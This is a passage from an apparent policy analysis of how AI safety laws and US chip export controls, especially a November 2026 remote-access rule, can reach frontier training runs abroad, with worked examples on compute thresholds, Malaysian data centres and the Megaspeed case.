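This is only a weak test of the earlier warnings, because SB 53 is much milder than SB 1047. If the threat to leave helped produce the milder law, it also removed the chance to see whether anyone would have left under the stricter one.

A threat to leave cannot always be dismissed, because some owners do move their headquarters over a law. In July 2024 Elon Musk announced that SpaceX and X would move theirs from California to Texas, citing a state law about schools and pupils' gender identity. That law was not about AI, however, and xAI had already chosen Tennessee for its training. In August, Musk supported SB 1047, California's AI safety bill.

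California kept legislating anyway. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes another round of bills in September 2026, including ones on chatbots and independent audits that Newsom had already signed.

### Why the EU delayed parts of the AI Act

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. The threat was about serving European customers rather than where OpenAI trained its models, and he withdrew it within days.

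Later that year, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models. They wanted to protect European developers, including the French company Mistral. Lancieri and colleagues cite Mistral as a company that partly succeeded in shaping EU rules to suit itself. The final Act still included binding duties for the most powerful models.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament and the member states both backed a delay in March 2026. The Commission said this was mainly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. It also wanted to reduce compliance costs, and the American government and many European companies were pressing for looser rules.

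Fear of losing training runs explains little of this. The high-risk rules apply to systems offered or used in the EU, no matter where the underlying model was trained, and the proposal kept the main duties for frontier models.

Fear of losing companies was a more plausible influence. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which the Commission cited in its plans for simpler rules, counted 147 start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that grew to be worth more than $1 billion. Forty of them had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Draghi stressed the shortage of European growth capital as well as the burden of regulation. Abiri cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who similarly argues that Europe's weak capital markets, bankruptcy rules and immigration policy hold back its technology industry far more than its digital laws do. If that is right,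 relaxing the AI Act would not keep many of these companies in Europe.

### Washington's fear is of China

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered onerous.

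Supporters of a federal override mostly argued that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies in a race with China. The law and policy site Just Security reviewed submissions to the White House and found the same worry about a "fragmented regulatory environment" in comments from Google, OpenAI and business groups. Lehane counted 781 state AI bills and asked that companies that voluntarily cooperated with the federal government be exempt from state laws like SB 1047.

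This lobbying suggests that leaving a state would not have solved the companies' problem. A company that could escape California's law by moving to Texas would have much less reason to ask Congress to override it. Whether a state law applies mostly depends on the model or the market where it is offered, so only a change in the law would help.

Governments can also soften rules when companies can't easily leave. Abiri describes how China's 2023 rules on generative AI dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement but kept strict controls on content. The Chinese government had little reason to fear that Baidu would move to California. It wanted Chinese developers to keep up with American ones, and it would want that even if companies couldn't relocate.

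The federal pressure has not stopped states from regulating AI. Illinois passed its frontier AI law seven months after Trump's order. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes growing tension in American AI governance as Newsom reviewed the latest bills.

### What tax and pollution rules show

Economists have studied corporate tax for much longer than AI law. Beer, de Mooij and Liu reviewed the research in 2020 and found that multinationals report about 1% more profit in a country for each percentage point it cuts from its tax rate. The companies move much of that profit on paper, through loans and internal prices. Feld and Heckemeyer's 2011 analysis of 45 studies is more relevant to data centres. They found that a one-point tax cut typically goes with about 2.5% more foreign investment, although that includes takeovers as well as new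 buildings.

Governments also respond to each other's tax cuts. Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano studied rich countries in the 1980s and 1990s and estimated that when the others cut their corporate tax rates by an average of one percentage point, a country cut its own by about 0.7 points. They found this pattern only among countries that let capital move freely, which suggests that governments were competing, not just imitating each other. This study is the best evidence from another field that the possibility that companies will leave can weaken a rule even when most of them stay.

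The effects of pollution rules seem smaller. Dechezleprêtre and Sato concluded in a 2017 review, which Abiri cites, that the effects on competitiveness are generally small. In an earlier study, they found that a 10% larger gap in industrial energy prices between two countries raised imports by only 0.2%. But some companies respond more strongly. Hanna found in 2010 that tighter American air pollution rules led the multinationals they covered to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and foreign output by 9%.

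A data centre is like a polluting factory in that it is expensive to build, needs a lot of energy and cannot be moved. But its owner has more freedom in choosing the first site, because a finished model is far easier to ship than steel or cement. Reported profits, which companies can shift between countries on paper, are a worse comparison for a training run, though a reasonable one for a dataset or a company's registered address.

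The legal difference matters more, because a factory owner can avoid a pollution rule by building abroad, whereas a developer cannot avoid most AI safety laws that way. Relocation in response to those laws should therefore be rarer than these studies suggest. The studies would be a better guide to a safety law that applied only to training on a country's own soil. If such a law cost developers as much as one extra percentage point of corporate tax, the investment estimate would imply roughly 2.5% less foreign investment, a real but limited loss. Even that estimate may not hold for frontier AI, because it is an average across thousands of firms and there are only a handful of frontier developers.

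### When strict rules spread instead

Competition between governments can also spread the stricter rule. After the EU required USB-C charging ports, Apple adopted them worldwide instead of making a separate European iPhone. Scholars call this the "Brussels effect". A company has reason to do the same with AI when a separate version would cost more than following the strict rule everywhere. If Larkfield could meet a European training rule for $60 million, but a second training run to serve everyone else would cost $200 million, it would follow the European rule for all its customers.

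Laws can spread from one government to another too. Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify* that California's SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Both states copied much of the law when they could have tried to attract developers who wanted to avoid it.

Lancieri and colleagues doubt that the EU will soon set the world's AI rules, because countries treat AI as a matter of security and industrial policy, and because Meta and Apple have held products back from Europe. They expect governments to insist on their own rules for computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate selectively on other matters.

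A country's bargaining power also depends on the size of its market, as OpenAI's British submission illustrates. The company expected developers with a European presence to follow whatever standards the EU set for labelling AI-generated content, and advised Britain not to write its own. It also warned that developers would probably "deprioritize the market" if Britain demanded more disclosure about training data than other countries did. A small country acting alone therefore has more reason to take such warnings seriously than the EU or California does.

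## How can a rule about chips or computing power reach a training run abroad?

A government cannot send inspectors into a foreign data centre without the host's consent, but it can attach conditions to things every frontier training run needs. Lawmakers have tried four such compute hooks: counting the computation that goes into a model, tracking advanced chips from country to country, requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, and limiting where companies may put chips and weights. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 uses parts of the last three.

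### Counting the computation

The EU's AI Act and the American state laws use a training-compute threshold to pick out the models that need the most oversight. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, while California and New York use 10^26.

The AI Act counts all the computation used to train a model. According to one of its recitals, this includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. California's law counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes. Both laws count computation regardless of where it took place.

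Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP in Malaysia to train a model, then 3 × 10^24 in Finland to refine it. The EU threshold applies to the total across countries, 1.1 × 10^25, so the model passes it even though neither country's share would have done so alone.

There are two common ways to estimate the figure. One starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed the developer achieved, and the time taken. The other starts from the model. Training takes roughly six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or piece of a word in the training data. A model with a trillion weights and 50 trillion tokens of data therefore needs about

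6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26 FLOP,

which is the size of the Larkfield run. (In models that use only some of their weights for each token, only those weights count.) A regulator in Brussels could compare the two estimates without visiting the data centre. It would still depend on the developer for most of the inputs, but a developer that wanted to understate the total would have to falsify both sets of figures consistently.

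A threshold alone does not give a government power over a foreign developer. The EU can apply its threshold to Merbau, the invented Singapore company, only because Merbau sells its model in Paris. Rules about chips can apply before the developer has trained anything.

### Following the chips

A government that controls chips first has to define which ones are powerful enough to restrict. The United States does this mainly with total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations. An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so both formats give the same TPP, about 15,840. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* gives the same figure for the H200. The H200 has more memory than the H100, but the Institute for Progress notes that their processing performance is the same.

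The United States also controls some chips below the main threshold of 4,800. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gives a lower limit of 1,600 for chips that also meet a second test, based on performance relative to chip area. Without the second test, a buyer could assemble a powerful cluster from many small chips, each below 4,800.

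Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American companies design. US export controls cover these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which applies to a foreign-made product if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself a direct product of such technology or software.

Suppose a company in Cambridge, England, designs an AI chip using American software. A Taiwanese factory makes the chip with American machines, and a dealer in Tokyo sells it to a data centre in Johor. The chip has never been in the United States, and none of the four companies is American. If the chip's total processing performance is high enough, US law still treats the sale from Tokyo to Johor as a "reexport", which may need a US licence. If the data centre later sells the chip to another company in Malaysia,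 that is an "in-country transfer", which may also need one.

Foreign companies have a practical reason to comply, because BIS can put them on its Entity List, which cuts them off from American technology. A Taiwanese chip factory could not easily replace its American machines, and a data centre operator could not easily replace Nvidia.

The rule for advanced chips originally applied only to certain destinations and customers. The Biden administration extended it to the whole world in January 2025, and the Trump administration kept this extension in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. US law now covers the chips wherever they go, so although not every sale needs a licence, BIS can require licences for another country without first having to bring the chips under US law.

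A factory may not know what kind of chip a customer has designed. US rules therefore require factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data centre chips unless there is evidence to the contrary. The November 2026 rule gives designers in countries subject to a licence requirement fewer ways to overcome that presumption. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to avoid the limits on Nvidia chips by designing its own chips and having a foreign factory make them.

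### Identifying the customer

BIS can use sales controls to learn who receives a chip, but the chip's user may be a remote customer on another continent. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to collect and check foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, much as banks check who opens an account. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have had to do the same.

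The proposal would also have required American cloud companies to tell the department when a foreign customer's work could result in a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which called for these reports, set a temporary threshold of 10^26 operations on a cluster able to perform 10^20 a second, or about 100,000 H100s.

The department had not issued a final rule when Biden left office in January 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back, which removed the main basis for reports on AI training. The order from Trump's first term that had called for the customer checks remained in place.

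Even if the rule had been finalized, it would not have covered many of the rentals described earlier. It applied only to American cloud companies, so a Japanese company renting out its own chips in Johor would not have had to report anything. A rule that applies to the chips themselves, wherever they are, can cover both American and foreign companies.

BIS has since added customer checks to its chip licences. Under the January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China, exporters must list remote users. They must also verify limits on remote access and on transfers of model weights, according to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. The November rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), goes further by requiring data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. A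 data centre operator in Johor therefore has to find out whether a customer registered in Singapore has a parent company in Hangzhou.

### Limiting where chips and weights may go

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, was the most ambitious attempt to control where models are trained. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for trusted countries and companies. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes the rule's three tiers of countries, and King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) gives the limits for each.

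| Tier | Countries | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Britain and Germany | No licence needed for companies from these countries or the United States |
| 2 | Most other countries, including Malaysia, India and Brazil | Approval presumed up to 790 million TPP per country for 2025–2027, then refusal |
| 3 | China, other countries in Group D:5, and Macau | Refusal presumed |

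The allocation for a tier 2 country equalled about 50,000 H100s. A government could double it by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and security. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, needed no licence and did not count towards that allocation.

A cloud company from the United States or a tier 1 country could apply for a special status that let it build data centres in most of the world without separate licences. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), it would have had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country. An American company would also have had to keep at least half of its chips in the United States.

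For an American company with a million H100-equivalents, these ceilings would have worked as follows:

| Location | Limit |
|---|---|
| United States | At least 500,000 |
| United States and tier 1 countries together | At least 750,000 |
| All tier 2 countries together | At most 250,000 |
| Any one tier 2 country | At most 70,000 |

The ceilings alone would not have kept frontier training out of Malaysia. A cluster of 70,000 H100-equivalents could finish the Larkfield run in about 130 days instead of 90. Google, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, could have put 350,000 of them in Malaysia.

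According to King & Spalding, a separate condition barred companies with the special status from training a closed model above 10^26 FLOP outside the United States and the allied countries without permission from BIS. They also could not rent out chips for such a run to a company from outside those countries. The White House said one aim of the special status was "keeping frontier training at home".

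Companies headquartered in tier 2 could apply, one country at a time, for a different status that would have let them buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 chips over two years. The rule therefore allowed some very large foreign clusters, but only under American security and reporting conditions.

The Diffusion Rule also covered the finished model. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that weights are valuable because other developers can often copy a model's design and code more easily than they can train new weights. The rule required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, with an exception for companies from the United States and allied countries if they stored the weights securely. It did not cover published weights or any closed model less powerful than the best open one.

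BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to these weights. If Merbau had trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, US law would have covered the weights because they were produced with chips that were themselves made with American technology. Merbau would have needed a licence to send its own model from Malaysia to Singapore, and BIS would have refused it by default because Merbau was from outside the allied countries.

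Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but shortly before that date the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 and stated that it had "never been enforced". So nobody knows whether the ceilings would have changed where companies built, although they may have influenced some plans in the four months when companies expected to have to comply.

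### A licence to serve Chinese customers

The remote-access rule has been in force since 19 November 2026. It applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States that supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in a Group D:5 country or Macau. The rule does not limit how much capacity a company may hold in a country.

The text uses "super intelligence", or SI, for what others call AI. BIS explains that the term comes from an executive order called *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The term does not limit the rule to a future, more powerful kind of AI. The rule covers the same families of advanced chips that BIS already controlled, except for separate high-bandwidth memory.

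BIS said in a 2009 opinion, which it confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule largely keeps that opinion and works around it by regulating the supply of chips to a data centre, based on who will use the chips.

Suppose a Japanese operator orders 2,000 B200 chips for its Johor data centre and plans to rent half of them to Yunqiao, the invented developer in Hangzhou.

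1. The supplier has to ask what the operator will use the chips for. US export law treats a supplier as having "knowledge" if it is aware of a high probability that something is true, so it cannot safely ignore warning signs.
2. The supplier checks whether the customer, or the customer's ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Group D:5 or Macau. Yunqiao does, and it would make no difference if it rented the chips through a Singapore subsidiary.
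3. The supplier adds up the TPP that Yunqiao will be able to use. At about 40,000 each, 1,000 B200s have an aggregate TPP of 40 million.
4. That exceeds the threshold of 12 million, so the supplier needs a licence before it delivers the chips.

BIS will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than its presumption of refusal when a Chinese company wants to buy the same chips for its own site in Johor. Case-by-case review also gives BIS wide discretion, and nobody can yet tell how often it will approve applications.

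The rule can also apply after delivery. If the Japanese operator had bought the chips for a bank and decided a year later to rent them to Yunqiao, it would need a licence for the change of use. Morrison Foerster notes that this requirement applies even to a company that took no part in the original purchase. US export law normally exempts foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American content, but the new rule makes no such exception for the chips it covers.

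An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. The rule adds together "linked data centres", which share resources, balance their workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two linked sites with 400 H100s each would count as one site with 800 and exceed the threshold. Two separate sites might each stay below it, but if Yunqiao used both for one training run, the connections needed would probably make them linked.

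BIS is less clear about how to count several Chinese customers. It refers to computing power for "companies" in one place and for "an entity" in another. If an operator rents 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, BIS could count 500 or 1,000. Morrison Foerster name the threshold and the method of adding up sites as important topics for public comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027. They also suggest that operators consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

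Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Applying by that date may not be enough if the operator is still waiting for an answer. An operator that continues to supply these companies without a licence will "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to an operator that needs new chips every year or two, but less so to one that is content with the chips it has.

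The licence requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, which choose the products, posts or videos to show each user. BIS considers them less of a security threat. The operator of a large Malaysian cluster would therefore not need a licence to rent it to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, for recommending videos. If ByteDance used those chips to train a language model at night, the exemption would presumably no longer apply. The operator would have to notice the change, which may be difficult if it can see only how busy the chips are.

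Every other use counts, including running a finished model, so the rule is broader than a ban on training abroad. It would affect a Chinese company that trained its model in Hangzhou and rented chips in Johor to answer questions from customers in Jakarta.

### Chips for five countries

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS says this is because the risk of diversion is high. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centre capacity in Malaysia that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

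Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments. Microsoft could expand a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian or Japanese competitor there would need one. Because opening late is expensive, the exemption may shift some of the region's new capacity to American cloud companies. Larkfield might rent from one of them simply because that company's chips arrived first.

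BIS can add countries to the list. It also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion of the rule, and may respond with import restrictions, stricter chip licensing or penalties for the companies involved. This gives Malaysia a reason to help enforce an American rule in its territory, even though it never agreed to it.

### What Congress may add

The November rule applies only when someone exports chips, reexports them or transfers them within a foreign country. So under this rule, Yunqiao could apparently still rent a cluster in Texas without a licence, although BIS requires one for a similar cluster in Johor.

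The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, but the Senate has not. The bill, from the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would let BIS close that gap, because the agency's authority would no longer depend on whether a chip had moved. It would also give BIS a firmer legal basis if an operator challenged the November rule by citing the agency's own view that cloud computing is not an export.

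Senators have proposed related measures. According to the Associated Press report, one would let Congress review licences to sell advanced chips to China. Another would ask the Commerce Department to track chips to detect whether they reached unauthorised places. A third would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reports that lawmakers want to include several export control measures in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

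### How small 12 million TPP is

The threshold sounds large, but an H100 has a TPP of 15,840, so 12 million TPP is only

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760 chips.

With B200s it takes about 300. Both are tiny next to the 100,000 H100-equivalents in the Larkfield example.

To compare the threshold with a safety law, one has to convert capacity into computation. In 16-bit arithmetic, the 760 chips have a combined peak speed of about 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. Training runs never reach the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% of the peak, 90 days (7.8 million seconds) of training amounts to

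7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

At that rate, the cluster would take about 386 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, more than ten years to reach the US threshold of 10^26, and over 30 years to finish the Larkfield run.

Total processing performance (TPP) takes bit length into account, but the safety laws count every operation equally. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can therefore perform twice as many FLOP with the same TPP.

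| Number format | FLOP in 90 days | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.3 × 10^24 | 386 days | 10.6 years |
| 8-bit | 4.7 × 10^24 | 193 days | 5.3 years |
| 4-bit | 9.3 × 10^24 | 96 days | 2.6 years |

The last row requires newer chips such as the B200, because the H100 cannot calculate with 4-bit numbers. The Institute for Progress judged in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that most training did not yet use 4-bit numbers. The 8-bit row is more realistic for many recent models. In either case, a cluster at the threshold is much too small for frontier training.

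The year before, BIS's Diffusion Rule had an exception for small orders that allowed 26.9 million TPP a year, more than twice the new threshold. A government notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, described this limit as "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models".

To cover only runs that could pass 10^25 FLOP within 90 days in 16-bit arithmetic, BIS could have set the threshold at about 51 million TPP, or 3,250 H100s. The threshold for 10^26 FLOP would have been ten times as high. A lower threshold makes sense because a customer can train for longer than 90 days or rent from several unconnected operators, and because an operator can count the chips it rents out much more easily than the FLOP its customers perform.

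Smaller clusters can also produce useful models. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips. The usual estimate of its training compute, based on the model's weights and data, is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A cluster at the threshold could perform that much computation in about four months. V3 was among the best open models of its time, yet its training compute was well below both the EU and the American thresholds.

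The threshold would also have covered the two smallest Chinese rentals described earlier. If the 300 servers in Malaysia held H100-class chips, their aggregate TPP was about 38 million, three times the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia had an aggregate TPP of about 92 million, nearly eight times the threshold.

The remote-access rule therefore applies to much smaller projects than the safety laws do, but to far fewer companies. A Johor operator needs a licence to rent 800 H100s to Yunqiao for a customer-service chatbot that poses no catastrophic risk. Larkfield has its headquarters in London, so it can rent 100,000 chips already running in the same town and train a model at thirty times the EU threshold without a BIS licence.

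## How well do compute hooks hold, and could they carry safety duties?

The remote-access rule of November 2026 quickly changed the plans of governments, banks and investors in Southeast Asia, but no public figures yet show whether Chinese developers are using fewer chips there. Even if the rule works as BIS intends, it will restrict who may train on American chips without regulating how they train.

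### The first weeks in Malaysia

On 18 November, the day before the US AI chip rule took effect, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centre operators should comply with it. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that he also promised to inform all 117 approved projects once the requirements were clear, and to ask Washington how the licences would work for operators that serve other companies. His statement created no duty under Malaysian law, but an operator that ignores US export controls risks losing its supply of chips.

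Banks had reacted even earlier. In *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, Teoh (2026) reported on 13 November that, according to bankers, about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled. The bankers expected delays of up to six months while they waited for Washington to clarify its plans. After BIS published the rule, a property consultant told Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, that investors in Johor had become more selective and projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could have trouble getting funds. An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian project said up to half of the capacity companies had signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen".

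That manager also gave a reason to be careful with such forecasts. Some operators had reserved much more electricity than they needed, to lock in the price, and had set half of it aside for Chinese clients. Malaysia's 117 approved projects could together draw about 23,500 megawatts, but Teoh puts the country's capacity at 1,400 megawatts. Many of the planned sites might never have opened, whatever the rules were.

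Approved investment had also slowed before November. Malaysia approved RM95.8 billion of data centre and cloud projects in the first half of 2026, an average of RM47.9 billion a quarter. The total for the first nine months was RM123.5 billion, which leaves RM27.7 billion for the third quarter. A few large projects can change a quarter's total, so a weak fourth quarter would not by itself show that the rule was the cause.

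| Development | Date | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Half of financing deals stalled | Reported 13 November | Unnamed bankers, before the rule |
| Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian contractor, fell by up to 19% | 17 November | Investors' expectations |
| Minister said operators should comply | 18 November | Announcement |
| BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies | 23 November | Legal restriction on supplies |
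| Malaysia said it would advise operators to avoid those companies | 24 November | Announcement of advice |

The share price comes from EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). None of these developments measures how much computing power Chinese companies are using. A large fall in that use would be surprising so soon, because data centres already serving them have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Garcia Herrero suggests watching chip rental prices, Malaysia's server imports, American licence approvals and cancelled leases. It will also matter whether American cloud companies take over the space that Chinese tenants leave.

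A second American policy could complicate any comparison. On 20 November, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, and said he had not yet told his own officials. He gave no rate, date or list of companies (Mollman, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, 2026). The research firm Kenanga has since estimated that the tax, which nobody has drafted, could affect about 10% of Malaysia's data centre pipeline (Xinhua, *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring*, 2026). If the tax were imposed, it would discourage the same American companies that the chip rule favours in Johor.

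### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, was one of Nvidia's largest customers. US officials have been investigating since 2024 whether it helped Chinese companies get restricted chips. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

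The blacklist is BIS's Entity List, so suppliers now need a licence to provide the seven companies with anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will refuse applications by default. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say that diversion had occurred.

The accusations against Megaspeed are of two kinds. One is that it sent restricted chips to China without a licence, which would be diversion. The other, reported by *The New York Times*, is that its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba. Until November, a non-Chinese company could generally provide that service without a licence. The report alone therefore doesn't show that anyone broke the law, though the service could have been illegal if a Chinese company controlled the operator.

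Malaysia's investment authority is advising every data centre operator not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies, according to Tan Ai Leng (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. The American listing alone blocks new supplies but leaves Megaspeed's existing chips running, whereas a landlord following the advice could end the lease and disconnect the power.

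### Chinese chips are a small but growing gap

The US can do little to enforce its export controls on chips that Chinese factories make for Chinese buyers. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US export rules, because their manufacture probably depended on American technology, but it has little power over a Chinese company that uses them in Inner Mongolia.

The best reply to this objection is Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei doubled its output every year while Nvidia's grew by 50% a year, Huawei would still need about 11 years to catch up. Garcia Herrero adds that Chinese AI chips have to compete with phone and car chips for production capacity at SMIC, the country's main chipmaker.

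However, a comparison of total output is too reassuring if the aim is to prevent any frontier run outside the controls. Huawei's Horinger site alone could in theory handle the Larkfield run. The controls do more to limit how many large runs Chinese developers can attempt at once, and how far they can scale them up, than to stop anyone in China from doing one.

Tighter controls may also speed up the development of Chinese chips by leading customers who would have preferred Nvidia to buy from Huawei. Beijing already pushes companies towards domestic chips, so the extra effect, which nobody has measured, could be modest.

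### Few inspectors, but cautious banks

BIS has to enforce its rule in many countries with a small staff. In 2025, researchers at CNAS, a Washington think tank, noted that BIS had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. Enforcement can also be slow. In the Megaspeed case, the listing came about two years after the investigation began. Singapore said in November that it had "received limited information or assistance" from the United States in its own 2025 investigation.

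BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the new rule. BIS must still answer operators' questions and judge their licence applications.

Banks make up for some of this weakness. One banker told Teoh that "no lender will touch you" once the United States opens an investigation. Garcia Herrero explains that this matters more in Southeast Asia than in the United States, where technology companies build about half of data centre capacity for their own use and can pay for it from earnings as well as by borrowing. In Southeast Asia, only 16% of capacity is self-built, and bank loans finance most of the rest.

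A bank can refuse to lend without proof that an operator broke the rule if it fears the operator might lose its chips before repaying the loan. This makes the threat of enforcement powerful but crude, because a bank may also refuse a lawful project merely for having many Chinese customers. The threat is weaker against an operator that has already repaid its loans or borrows from Chinese banks. Fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion to a ByteDance loan that reports link to data centres in the region.

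### The host government still has to help

American officials cannot enter a building in Johor without Malaysia's consent. Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips or require data centres to reveal who uses them. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to send American AI chips out of the country. The permit helps against diversion, but gives the government no information about a training run whose chips stay in Johor.

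Malaysia became more cooperative as the pressure grew. On 12 November, Johari said he could not see which law would let him investigate Speedmatrix if it had bought chips for its own data centres. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported that he was considering a law to fill part of the gap by requiring companies planning data centres to disclose the operator, location and number of chips. Within a week Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix, and less than a week after that it announced the advice to operators.

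So the American threat to restrict chips can persuade a host state to help. Johari's register would give Malaysia some of the information it lacked when engineers arrived from Beijing with hard drives in 2025. But it would not show who was renting the chips or what they were training unless the final law required more than he described.

Malaysia's help also depends on its need for American chips. A country that could get enough chips from Huawei, or had little interest in data centres, would have less reason to cooperate. Malaysia has also agreed only to keep chips from unauthorised users, not to supervise the safety of anyone's model.

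### Washington could trade the rule away

The United States and China have extended a trade truce until 10 January 2027. The truce ends nine days before public comments on the rule close and more than a month before existing operators need their licences. Garcia Herrero expects the rule's future to depend on the trade talks, in which China can use its control of rare earths as leverage.

The two governments have bargained over export controls before. In September 2025, BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones. That November, it suspended the change for a year as part of the original truce. The Megaspeed listing was the first addition to the Entity List since October 2025, which is consistent with Washington having held back but doesn't prove it.

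Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side in the talks, and his department helped write the new rule. That may make him defend it more firmly, or he may have wanted a rule he could trade away. Congress could make a concession politically difficult, since the House has backed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority. But that bill would not require BIS to keep this rule.

A safety duty attached to the rule would be just as exposed. The truce also covers soybean purchases, so a government that needed progress on soybeans could relax a chip licence and any safety tests it required. More promisingly for safety, *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, reports that in the same negotiations Bessent and Chinese leaders discussed a separate AI dialogue, with a channel for communicating about serious incidents. An agreement of that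 kind could survive changes in the chip rule.

### Thresholds become outdated

Developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less computation. In 2024 research for Epoch AI, Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that pace, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take an eighth as much, 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, in two years. It would then fall below California's threshold and only just exceed the EU's.

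BIS's limit of 12 million TPP is much lower, but it would become outdated too. In 90 days, a cluster at the limit can do roughly 1/130 of the Larkfield run. Seven halvings of the compute needed to train an equivalent model would close that gap in under five years. The Larkfield model would probably no longer be near the frontier by then, but it could still do harm.

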